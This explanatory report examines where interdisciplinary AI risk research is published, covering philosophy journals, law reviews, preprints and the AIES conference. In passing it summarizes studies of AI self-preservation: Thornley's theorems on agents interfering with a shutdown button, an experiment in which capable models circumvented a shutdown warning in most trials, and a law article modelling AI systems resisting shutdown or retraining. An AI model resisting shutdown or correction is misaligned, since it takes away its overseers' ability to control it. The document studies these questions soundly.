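# Where cross-disciplinary AI risk research gets published, and what the lack of a recognized venue cost it

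## What a publication venue does and why this work falls between fields

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) draws on several academic fields. Computer scientists study how AI systems behave and where they fail, philosophers ask what it would take for a system to have goals of its own, and lawyers and economists work on rules for the companies that build such systems. Much of this research stays inside one field and appears where that field usually publishes. Some of it needs two or three fields at once, and some researchers who write it complain that they have no proper place to publish it. The *Alignment Journal*, which is meant for such research, began in 2026.

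The complaint is about venues, which are the journals, conferences, workshops and repositories where researchers make their work public. Testing the complaint requires knowing what a venue does for a paper and which of those services this work has lacked.

### Dating, certifying, distributing, preserving

Mabe (2009), in *Scholarly Publishing*, traces the modern journal to Henry Oldenburg, a secretary of the Royal Society in London, who started *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665. Experimenters were reluctant to share a result until their claim to it was secure. Oldenburg printed each author's name and the date he received the manuscript, which settled who came first. The Society's Council read the contributions and approved only some of them. Monthly issues brought those to readers and together formed a permanent record. Scholars of publishing call these four functions registration,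 certification, awareness and archiving.

Certification now mostly means peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a venue accepts it. According to Mabe, an editor picks two or more scholars "from the same academic community as the author" and asks them whether the work is original, the method is sound, the evidence supports the conclusions and the author has credited earlier work. A favorable review shows that people who know the subject found the paper worth taking seriously, but not that the paper is correct. When a paper belongs to three academic communities, the editor has no obvious set of peers to choose from.

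Certification is also the function the internet has done least to make easier to provide. Warner (2003), in *Eprints and the Open Archives Initiative*, observed that arXiv, where physicists post their papers, handled registration, awareness and, to some extent, archiving, but gave "almost no certification". Physicists who relied on arXiv to spread their work still sent it to journals, because they needed peer review for promotion and funding.

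*Publishing Without Journals (2026)* proposes to complete the separation by having authors deposit papers openly and reviewers assess them in public, under their own names, with no end date. It concedes in its conclusion that the hard part is social, because scholars would have to review without an editor pressing them, and evaluators would have to learn to read a paper's review history instead of relying on the journal's name. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, give a reason to doubt that certification can stand alone. They describe it as a negotiation between an author and a community over how large a claim the author may make. The journal's reputation supplies the frame of reference for that negotiation, and without such a frame the community has nothing to judge the claim against.

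This disagreement matters a lot for work that crosses fields. If certification needs an established community behind it, posting a cross-field paper online makes it available but leaves it uncertified. If certification doesn't need one, reviewers from several fields could each sign an opinion on the same posted paper, and the lack of a journal would matter much less.

### How fields divide the work

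Computer scientists certify their papers mainly through conferences. *Beyond Journals* (2026) cites a report by the German Research Foundation according to which computer science is the only field where conference papers play the central role. These conferences follow a fixed yearly calendar. For the 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, authors had to submit abstracts by May 4 for sessions in December. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) counts 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, of which the chairs accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Machine learning also has journals that review papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) has made room in its December program for 88 papers from three of them, far fewer than in the main track.

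Philosophers rely on journals, and the best-known ones accept very little. PJIP (2024), a directory of philosophy journals, gathered acceptance rates for 50 of them, mostly for 2023. The mean was 21.1%, close to the NeurIPS figure, but *Ethics* accepted 1.5% and the *Philosophical Review* 2.2%. External review took 94.7 days on average at the 27 journals with data, and the quickest managed it in 60. The Journal of Philosophy publishes about thirty papers a year and reports that in the spring of 2024 an author waited 127 days on average for a rejection with comments. Many papers never reach a reviewer. Of the 403 that the same journal received in the first half of 2025, the editors had turned down 192 without review by July 1, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025). (Such a refusal is a desk rejection. The "one number" of the title was a single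 acceptance, which looks worse than it is, since it leaves out papers that arrived in 2024 and won acceptance in 2025.)

American legal scholars publish in law reviews, which law students usually edit. The students choose the articles, often without sending them to outside experts. A professor may offer one manuscript to many reviews at once, which journals in most other fields forbid.

Preprint servers bypass all of these customs. They host preprints, which are papers made public before peer review or without it. ArXiv serves computer science, among other fields, and SSRN serves law and economics. A server dates each paper and makes it available within days, subject to rules that vary by server. Readers then have to decide for themselves what to read. In *A response to the commentaries on CoRR*, Halpern described how he did this when arXiv's computer science section held only about 1,600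 papers. He relied on the author's reputation, colleagues' recommendations, references in other papers and a quick look at the abstract. This method suits readers who already know the people involved, but a law professor who comes across a preprint in game theory has much less to go on.

### An invented paper about liability

In this report, cross-disciplinary AI risk work means research on serious harms from advanced AI whose argument depends on the methods of more than one academic field, so that the argument would fail if one field's contribution did. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes a much broader definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, such as work on bias and privacy. Most of the research it surveys would not qualify as cross-disciplinary here, because reviewers from a single field could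 assess the whole argument.

An invented paper, with made-up numbers, illustrates such dependence. It proposes a liability rule for AI developers. A company that caused a true catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, so the threat of a later lawsuit does little to make it careful. Under the proposed rule, a developer whose AI system causes a smaller accident would therefore pay for that accident plus a sum for the catastrophe that the same fault could have caused. Courts would set these sums so that on average they equal the expected catastrophic harm.

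A game-theoretic model supports the rule. Two companies race to build a system, and the winner earns *V*. Each chooses a level of care *c* between 0 and 1. Care costs time, so a company's chance of winning is (1 + the rival's care − its own care) / 2. A winner that took no care would owe *D* in damages on average, and one that took care *c* would owe *D*(1 − *c*). Each company picks the *c* that maximizes

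chance of winning × (*V* − *D*(1 − *c*)).

At equilibrium, where neither company gains by changing its choice alone, both take no care if *D* is half of *V* or less, so weak liability in this model has the same effect as none. When *D* is between half of *V* and *V*, each chooses *c* = 2 − *V*/*D*. Both take full care once *D* reaches *V*.

How large *D* should be is a philosophical question. Suppose the prize is $10 billion and a careless winner runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is then $10 billion, just enough for the model to predict full care. A critic will object that any harm, however improbable, can dominate this calculation if someone imagines it large enough, and that sensible people ignore risks below some threshold. The reply in the invented paper is that small risks add up. If a thousand projects each ran this risk independently, the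 chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. If the critic is right and the threshold is above one in a thousand, the catastrophe drops out of *D* and the model predicts no care.

| Reviewers | What they could judge | What they could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game theorists in computer science or economics | Whether the equilibrium follows, and whether it survives a third company or an unequal start | Whether a court may charge for harm that has not happened; whether the reply about small risks works |
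| Law review editors and law professors | Whether the rule fits accident law, how a plaintiff would prove the fault, whether insurers would cover it | The derivation; the dispute over thresholds |
| Philosophers | Whether the reply to the critic works, and whether earlier writers have already answered it | Whether existing law leaves room for the rule; whether real companies race as the model supposes |

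The divisions between fields are less sharp in practice. Some philosophers specialize in decision theory and could check the algebra in minutes, and some law professors hold doctorates in economics. But an editor cannot count on finding one of them as a reviewer.

Halpern met a milder version of the problem with papers he wanted both economists and computer scientists to read. He would stress different points to each group and could assume different background, but journals did not allow him to submit much the same paper twice, so he had to choose one community. He suggested letting each community certify its own part of a single online paper. That would help the liability paper, but no one would examine how its parts fit together, so three favorable reviews, one from each field, could all miss a problem there. For example, the one-in-a-thousand figure is known in the model, but a plaintiff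 has to prove it in court, and a philosopher may doubt that anyone is entitled to so exact a number.

### Three different complaints

Rejections alone are poor evidence that no venue accepts this work, which is what people may mean when they call it homeless. A journal that takes fewer than 2 papers in 100 rejects nearly everything, so the rejection rate has to be compared with that of single-field papers of similar quality. Authors in other areas do report the problem. *Not real or too soft? (2025)* surveyed people who do interdisciplinary research in software engineering, who said that reviewers often called their work out of scope or lacked the expertise to judge it, though these are authors' accounts of their own reviews.

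Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, had better data, covering 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 science and technology journals between 2018 and 2022. They measured how far each paper's topic spanned disciplines, using its title and abstract, and separately how far its references did. A paper one standard deviation higher on topic was 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while one standard deviation higher on references was associated with a 0.9-point greater chance. Papers that scored high on both faced no penalty for their topic, and journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary showed no penalty on either measure. In a shorter report on the same data, *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*, they add that both measures were associated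 with worse outcomes at single-discipline journals. These are modest correlations, from a publisher with no law or philosophy journals. They make a general refusal to publish cross-field work look unlikely. They also don't rule out an explanation that Xiang and colleagues raise, that authors who divide their effort between fields sometimes write weaker papers.

A different complaint is that several venues accept parts of the work but none is the recognized venue for all of it. The liability paper could become three papers: the model at a conference, the rule in a law review, and the reply to the critic in a philosophy journal. All three might do well, but the argument that joins them would not be published. Authors often cannot undo the split, because many venues are archival, so their version is the permanent record and the author may not publish it again elsewhere. In *Background*, the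 mathematics publisher MSP lists what journals do and goes beyond the usual four functions to include outlining a subfield and its community. This matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, disciplinary boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and how they set standards for one another, and the effect is stronger once journals and conferences have fixed those boundaries in place.

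The last complaint is that the existing venues carry little weight. Mabe notes that funders and universities judge researchers partly by the reputation of the journals they publish in. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research (2011)* argues that formal journal rankings can put interdisciplinary work at a disadvantage even where reviewers treat it fairly. It also found that quantitative studies had not firmly supported the widespread impression that peer review is biased against such work.

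A new journal can give this research a home as soon as it opens, but it can't offer prestige, because a journal's reputation comes from the authors and articles already associated with it, and a new one has few of either. A young researcher with a job application due might even be better off publishing elsewhere.

A gap in venues, if there was one, also doesn't show that anyone lost by it. The papers may have drawn fewer citations than they would have in a recognized venue, but a widely read preprint can easily draw more than a journal article. Their authors may have missed out on credit, meaning recognition in hiring, promotion, admissions and grants. That can happen even to a heavily cited author if the committee counts only certain journals. If the field lost academic legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outside researchers that its questions and methods are proper scholarship, the cause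 may have been the lack of a journal, or those researchers may have read the arguments and found them weak.

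## The case for philosophy journals and law reviews

Researchers can work around the missing venue by writing each paper for a single field that already has good journals. A philosopher can publish the philosophical part of an argument in a philosophy journal, and a lawyer can publish the legal part in a law review, without waiting for someone to found a new journal. University committees know the established journals, so a paper in one of them counts as soon as it appears. The editors also know who can check the argument. Most of the readers have no prior interest in AI risk, and researchers need to convince such readers if they want outsiders to take the field seriously.

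Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk post, asked where to publish research on AI governance, which deals with the laws and institutions that might control AI. Anderljung, in *All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*, recommended the most prestigious journals in the author's own field, other things being equal, though he warned that this "might not be worth the effort". His examples for political scientists included *International Organization*. He also listed journals that were less prestigious but more open to the subject, including *AI & Society* and *Global Policy*.

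Another suggestion from the same discussion was to find articles similar to your own, see where they appeared, and mention them in the letter to the editor to show that the topic suits the journal. LessWrong Wiki's *AI safety venues*, an old page from another forum popular with AI risk researchers, listed journals and conferences that had published on superintelligence or AI risk. This approach only works if a journal has already published something similar. One participant had published such work in the *Melbourne Journal of International Law* and recommended special issues on technology as a way into well-known journals that usually avoid the subject. Another saw a trade-off between posting research online quickly and building a respectable academic field, and mostly favored speed, but made an exception for doctoral papers because they already have an academic form.

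### What philosophy journals ask for

A philosophy journal sends each paper it doesn't desk-reject to one or more referees, who often don't know who wrote it. They recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. The author can't submit the paper elsewhere during review, so three rejections in a row take more than nine months at PJIP's average time for external review.

Referees also expect a paper to engage with the existing literature by showing which debate it belongs to and what it adds. This is hard on people who learned about AI risk from online posts, but it is reasonable. Philosophers have argued for decades about rational preference and small probabilities, and an argument that looks new to a computer scientist may already have a published refutation.

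*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) brought a problem from outside philosophy to *Philosophical Studies*. The problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley admits that this is more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, so he starts from decision theory. Philosophers usually divide that subject into a descriptive branch, about how agents actually behave, and a normative branch, about how rational agents behave. He argues for a third, "constructive decision theory", about how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do. He expects a solution to require stating conditions on an agent's preferences and proving what follows from them, which decision theorists already know how to do. The paper's subtitle changed from *Three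 Theorems* in an earlier version to *An AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists*, which names the readers he wanted.

The first theorem concerns an agent with three options. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it expects a probability *g* that someone will press it. It can lower that probability to *f* by interfering, or raise it to *h*. Suppose *g* is 50%, *f* is 10%, and the agent would rather keep running. Interfering gives it a 90% chance of the outcome it prefers, against 50% if it does nothing, so it interferes. Most of the work lies in finding the conditions under which this must happen, because a designer who wants a different result has to make one of them fail. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. According to the third, agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence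 the button later.

Thornley spends much of the paper translating between fields. He cites about a dozen earlier papers on the problem, mostly by AI researchers, and explains how his theorems are more general. He also warns decision theorists that he uses "state" as much of machine learning does, to mean the condition of the environment at a particular time, whereas they use it to mean a way the world could be, for all the agent knows.

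Thornley posted the paper on arXiv on March 7, 2024. The journal accepted it on April 8 and published it online on June 19. Thornley may have submitted it well before March, so these dates don't show how long the review took.

### What expert readers add

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) is a good example of the scrutiny that an argument can get from specialists. Thorstad examines the six assumptions behind Thornley's first theorem. He doesn't dispute five of them, which are familiar to decision theorists, though he notes that some theorists reject principles of this kind. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Thorstad observes that some natural responses to the problem deny this. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would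 prefer to eat it if nobody objected, but his preference may change when he is asked to drop it. Perhaps an AI agent's preferences could depend on requests in the same way.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he objects to its use in arguments for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Those arguments require that an AI system be hard to stop when its actions would lead to such a disaster, and he thinks this takes substantial further assumptions about the system's goals. An agent whose goals include human welfare might well accept shutdown in that situation, even if it would resist in others.

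Thorstad also examines an experiment, which is further from a philosopher's usual work. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake, and that an instruction to comply cut the behavior to 2% or less in two of the three models, though it remained at 72% in the third. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in the models they tested by explaining how to comply with the request. An experimenter could have made these criticisms too, so a philosophy referee may be able to judge more of a cross-field paper than the division into fields suggests.

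*Philosophical Studies* deserves only part of the credit for this. Thorstad's paper is a preprint from two years after Thornley's, which he could have read on arXiv. But he could identify exactly which assumption to question because Thornley had written in the form decision theorists use.

### How the subject got into philosophy journals

Other authors have used more traditional forms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini test their broad definition of AI safety by looking for conflicts with how people in the field talk. Philosophers have long tested definitions of knowledge and causation this way, so a referee can follow the method without knowing much about AI. This paper also appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, in 2025, according to *Results for 'AI safety'* on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. PhilArchive lists another paper as forthcoming there, by Christian Tarsney, who argues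 that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Philosophy Compass*, surveys the main approaches to AI safety and gives later authors a source in a philosophy journal to cite for the basics.

Money helped bring some of this about. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. According to its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows produced eighteen papers and created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. The referees may have been as strict as usual, but the regular editors' interest was not the only reason the topic reached the journal. However, Lazar's *Normative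 Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies* (2024) announced a separate collection with eight papers already out, so the journal's interest in AI went beyond one fellowship.

### Journals between the fields

An author who doesn't want to recast a paper for philosophers can try a journal about technology and society, such as *AI & Society*, *Minds and Machines* or *Ethics and Information Technology*, or a policy journal such as *Global Policy*. These have published work on AI risk for some time. The LessWrong Wiki page lists several papers in *AI & Society*, including *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competition to develop AI, and another about reconciling people who worry about near-term AI with those who worry about the long term. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*, the same journal later published an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico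 Kirk-Giannini that language agents, a type of AI system, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini also published a four-page piece, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, in *Philosophy and Technology*.

The number of such places is growing. *CFP* (Dias, 2026) invited papers on the ethics, safety and governance of AI agents for a collection in *AI and Ethics*, due by the end of May. *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”* (Löhr) introduces an independent open-access journal whose first article, by Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne, classifies the ways humanity might survive advanced AI.

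Their weak point is reputation, as Anderljung's two lists imply. A commenter on another forum ranked one journal that publishes many papers on AI ethics as "C-tier". The commenter said that it had standards and people cited it, but that not everyone even in its subfield read it, and that AI ethics lacked the respectable mid-ranked journals that medical and legal ethics have. This is one person's opinion of one journal, but it matches the choice authors describe between a journal that would impress a committee and one that would welcome the topic.

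The publications so far are also weak evidence about whether outsiders can get published. Goldstein or Kirk-Giannini wrote or co-wrote five of the papers in these philosophy and technology journals, and both are professional philosophers who know what referees want. A computer scientist with an equally good argument might have found it harder to publish.

### How law students choose articles

Because law reviews leave the choice to students, they mostly avoid the search for a qualified referee. Authors usually submit through Scholastica, a company that runs a submission platform. Scholastica's *Law Review Author Guide* puts its coverage at over 80% of the top general law reviews. Scholastica also explains the usual customs in a guide for authors. With invented dates, a submission might go like this:

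1. On February 10, early in the spring season (there is another in August and September), a law professor sends the same manuscript to forty reviews.
2. On February 22, a lower-ranked review makes an offer and gives her two weeks to decide. About half of all offers on Scholastica come within 12 days of submission, and 90% within 45.
3. She tells the reviews she would prefer about the offer and asks them to decide before it runs out on March 8. This is an expedited review request.
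4. On March 5, one of them makes an offer with a one-week deadline, which is typical of reviews in the top 50 to 100. She uses this offer to hurry the reviews ranked still higher.
5. On March 12, she accepts the best offer she has and withdraws the manuscript everywhere else.

Some reviews also let an author submit exclusively to them for one to three weeks, and usually guarantee a decision in return. The author gets a prompt answer, but Scholastica says exclusive submission doesn't improve the chance of acceptance.

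Law reviews differ in how they select articles. According to the University of Pittsburgh Law Review's *Review Process*, at least two editors read every submission. The strongest go on to a committee vote, a preemption check (a search for earlier work that makes the same argument), peer review by the student staff and a vote of the editorial board. Peter Salib, a University of Houston law professor who once worked on a law review, described the Harvard Law Review's process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). As he understood it, the whole membership, perhaps sixty students, discusses an article and votes on it. The editors have no formal specialties, but if one happens to know game theory, the others can listen to that person before they vote.

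Law review editors' screening is less reliable when rushed. In *Expedited Review Requests*, the Florida State University Law Review asks for at least seven to ten days and warns that with less time its editors may review a piece more briefly or not at all. A professor who gets a one-week offer from another journal and waits a day to report it has already missed that minimum. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, complained that multiple submissions and expedited requests overwhelm student editors, and suggested requiring authors to accept the first offer they get. Pittsburgh's editors, however, say they never skip a stage of review to meet a deadline.

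Student editors who can't judge an argument in an unfamiliar field have to go by other signs of quality. Scholastica reports that editors will often pick a good paper with perfect citations over a better one with messy citations, partly because it means less work. It also expects cover letters to briefly describe the author, so editors usually know who wrote the paper. This can help newcomers too, since some editors like to discover an author. But an AI researcher with no legal training would look weak by these measures even if the argument was sound.

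Law reviews do offer a lot of space. The George Washington Law Review strongly prefers pieces under 30,000 words, including footnotes, which still leaves room to explain a technical system, introduce a model, answer objections and then discuss the law. Thornley's article is 28 journal pages long, while the two law review articles on AI risk discussed next are roughly 70 and 90 pages.

### Two arguments that law reviews accepted

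*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) began with an idea from the AI risk community. Cullen O'Keefe had posted early versions in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. Readers there debated whether following the law would add anything to following human preferences. A commenter on the first post, *Law-Following AI 1*, thought an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway.

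The version in the *Fordham Law Review* begins by explaining that law is addressed to humans, and that even corporations are regulated through the humans who act for them. An AI agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and holding its owner liable may not be enough, especially in government, where officials often have immunity. The authors propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to obey. They compare this with the invention of corporate personhood, an earlier case in which the law recognized a new kind of actor. They then spend many pages on earlier legal scholarship, much of it based on the assumption that programmers would have to translate each law into code, and argue that current AI systems can read laws as they stand. A later section returns to the comparison with human preferences and argues that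 aligning AI to law is more legitimate than aligning it to values.

Salib wrote the other article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), with the philosopher Goldstein. They ask what the law should do about AI systems that are as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with human goals. Today such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to shut it down or retrain it, because a replacement with goals closer to the developer's would be worth more. The system would want to prevent that, since it couldn't achieve its goals afterwards. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

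Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a fight is worth 1 to each, and an attack on a peaceful opponent gives the attacker 5 and the victim 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which corporations already have, so that humans and AI systems can trade. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 7 and neither side gains by breaking it. They argue that a right not to be shut down would work less well on its own, because humans couldn't credibly promise to honor it as AI systems became more powerful, and because it would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense.

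With these made-up payoffs, though, fighting is still an equilibrium even with trade, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect peace, so the argument also needs a reason for them to expect it. A game theorist would ask about this at once, but student editors might not, since Salib says game theory is a minority method even among lawyers who use economics.

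Salib and Goldstein got their expert criticism elsewhere. They thank participants in workshops at two law schools, two Oxford research institutes and the Center for AI Safety. When Salib presented the paper at Fordham Law School in the fall of 2024, the faculty immediately questioned whether the payoffs were right. Legal academics also asked whether an AI system has a stable enough identity to own property or keep a contract, while readers from the AI risk community were more interested in what would limit the supply of AI labor. The identity question shows a benefit of writing for lawyers, because the answer affects whether the remedy could work at all. But Salib and Goldstein had to seek this criticism out, and someone with fewer contacts could publish in the same place without it.

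### Whether openness makes up for weak checking

Salib's experience suggests that law reviews had become open to the subject by 2025. When he presented an earlier paper to law faculties, he spent most of his time trying to persuade them that near-future AI systems might have goals and pursue them. He thought his paper with Goldstein might never find a publisher, but the *Virginia Law Review* accepted it. Salib and Goldstein cite other examples, including Noam Kolt's article on governing AI agents, forthcoming in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, and Chinmayi Sharma's proposal in the *Washington University Law Review* to make AI engineering a licensed profession.

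Accepted articles don't show how many similar ones the student editors rejected. Both articles described here also had at least one author with a law school post, which editors would have noticed.

Acceptance is fast, but publication is slow. Salib and Goldstein posted a draft on PhilArchive on August 1, 2024, and had it accepted by the following June, but the article didn't appear in print until 2026. They used the time to update it, and the printed version mentions an AI model released in February 2026.

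Salib himself said that, to a first approximation, "no one reads law review articles, not even law professors". He compared them to long nonfiction books that people consult for a particular chapter. They have influence later, if at all, when a judge or an official needs an idea and finds one that lawyers already take seriously. His example was Lina Khan, who as a student argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that big companies could be harmful even when they kept prices low. President Biden later made her chair of the Federal Trade Commission. This is only one very successful article, but it explains why somebody who expects a sudden demand for AI legislation would want a worked-out proposal in a law review beforehand.

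The law-following article found an audience faster. O'Keefe and colleagues presented it on the ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, whose members draft model laws. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields met to discuss it in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). O'Keefe and one of his co-authors are directors of that institute, and a draft had been on SSRN since May, so it is hard to say how much the *Fordham Law Review* contributed. Lawyers' interest also has limits. Salib mentioned a "mountain" of law review articles on bias in AI systems, whose authors mostly have no interest in existential risk.

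### The part that joins the fields

The main objection to writing for one field is that the author has to cut the argument that connects the fields. This happened to some extent with the shutdown paper. Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions make the agent safe to shut down, and a way to train agents that meet them. His paper proves only that agents meeting certain innocuous-looking conditions will often try to manipulate the button. Designers therefore have to break at least one of those conditions, but the paper leaves open which one and how to train the agent. It was sensible to stop there, because the theorems are useful on their own, but a paper whose main point was that a training method and a proof fit together might have had trouble in the same journal.

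Salib and Goldstein's conclusion about legal rights depends on their game theory, and they could publish both in one article without making such a cut. A law review could take both parts because it had the space and its editors weren't looking for a contribution to game theory. Salib and Goldstein still had to put a legal question first and use everything else to help answer it.

The hypothetical liability paper would probably also do best in a law review. Lawyers would recognize its rule about damages as a legal topic, and Gabriel Weil's article on strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, which Salib and Goldstein list as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, is on a similar subject. The model of two racing companies and the reply about small risks could each have a section. A philosophy journal would want only the reply, with much more discussion of existing work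 on improbable disasters, and *AI & Society*, which published *Racing to the Precipice*, might take the race model. A law review would print the whole argument, but nobody there would have to check the equilibrium or know the philosophical literature.

An author with enough time could first publish the model and the reply in specialist journals, then cite both in a law review article that combines them. The earlier papers would have to leave out the rule so that it survived a preemption check. Judging by the delays at philosophy journals, this could easily add a year or more. Experts would then have checked the model and the reply, but it would still be up to the student editors and anyone who had commented on the draft to check whether a court could rely on a probability taken from the model.

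## The case for AIES and for machine-learning conferences and workshops

A law review can print an argument that draws on several fields, but its student editors can't check all of it. A conference could publish and check such an argument if it recruited reviewers from each field to read the same paper. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began in 2018 with roughly this aim. Some AI risk researchers prefer the big machine-learning conferences. Most reviewers there come from a single field, machine learning, but people in that field build the systems in question.

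### How AIES began

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded the conference. The ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) published the first call for papers in *New Conference* (2017). The founders were concerned about biased data, lost jobs and value alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values). They argued that only a "multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort" could find the best ways to address these concerns, and named ten disciplines, from computer science to history. Their list of welcome topics included "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" as well as fairness and AI's effect on the workforce, so the conference was open to research on catastrophic risk from the start.

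They chose the program chairs on the same principle. According to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova covered AI, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University covered law, Huw Price of Cambridge covered philosophy, and Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, covered AI and jobs. The first meeting, in New Orleans in February 2018, sold out with over 300 people registered. That shows real interest, though many of the computer scientists were coming to the city anyway for AAAI's much larger main conference, which followed directly afterwards.

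The founders also anticipated that an archival conference version could later keep a paper out of a journal. AIES therefore let authors publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, and required them to keep the link working for at least two years. AIES (2026) still offers this option in its latest call, and reviewers treat these papers like any others. Authors who choose the abstract may submit a paper that is already under review at a journal. The 2026 proceedings from AAAI (2026) show the option in use, with extended abstracts of one paper on care ethics in people's relationships with language models and another on testing those models as language teachers.

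### Growth and acceptance rates

The conference had grown much bigger by its ninth meeting, held in Malmö, Sweden, on October 12–14, 2026. The AIES (2025) program guide gives the figures for the first eight years, and the acceptance rates below follow from them.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Program committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 37.7% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 31.8% | 88 |
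| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 33.6% | 80 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38.1% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 33.6% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 28.7% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32.1% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 31.8% | 690 |

(The program chairs' welcome in the same guide puts the number of papers at the first meeting at 57, not 61.)

Submissions to AIES tripled between 2023 and 2025, but the acceptance rate stayed near a third. The conference's co-chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive so far. It had the most submissions, but the acceptance rate was lower in 2023. AIES is somewhat easier to get into than the NeurIPS main track, which accepts about a quarter of submissions, and far easier than *Ethics* or the *Philosophical Review*. Scarce places therefore can't fully explain why an author is repeatedly rejected from AIES.

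Review is also fairly quick. The submission deadline for the 2026 meeting was May 21, and authors were due a decision eight weeks later, on July 16. However, an author who misses the deadline has to wait a year, and AAAI (2026) requires somebody to present each accepted paper in person. Travel is a real expense for independent researchers and for academics whose departments don't pay for it.

### Who reviews a paper

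In 2017 the founders promised a committee with experts in all the relevant areas. Authors now register a title and an abstract a week before the deadline and say which areas the paper belongs to, so that the program chairs can adjust the committee to fit the expected papers. Reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names. AIES also invited researchers to nominate themselves or colleagues for the 2026 committee, which makes it easier for a law professor or philosopher whom the organizers have never met to join.

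The committee grew faster than the submissions did. If every paper needed three reviews, each member would have had about eleven to write in 2018 and three or four in 2025. The larger committee gives the chairs a better chance of finding a suitable reviewer for an unusual paper, though how much better depends on how many of the new members are lawyers and philosophers.

Suppose the committee is 60% computer scientists, 20% lawyers and 20% philosophers (these numbers are invented). If the chairs picked three reviewers at random, the chance of getting one from each field would be only about 14% (6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2). So the benefit of a mixed committee depends almost entirely on how the chairs match reviewers to papers. The areas that authors declare should help the chairs do this, but the call doesn't guarantee that a paper relying on three fields will get a reviewer from each. A paper on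 liability could still go to three computer scientists, who might miss a legal error because the argument seems plausible to them.

The 2026 call also asks authors to write for this multidisciplinary audience and to make their methodological commitments explicit. This is useful because a game theorist has to explain what an equilibrium means, but the explanations count towards a ten-page limit. References don't count as long as they contain no discussion, so a law professor who is used to arguing in her footnotes would have to cut most of them or move the arguments into the text.

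### Some AI risk papers at AIES

Several early papers show what a mixed conference could publish. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented at the first meeting, has no experiment or theorem for a machine-learning reviewer to check. They argued that a race to develop AI could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely, and that describing AI development as a race carries its own risks. They wanted researchers to describe the work in terms that encourage cooperation.

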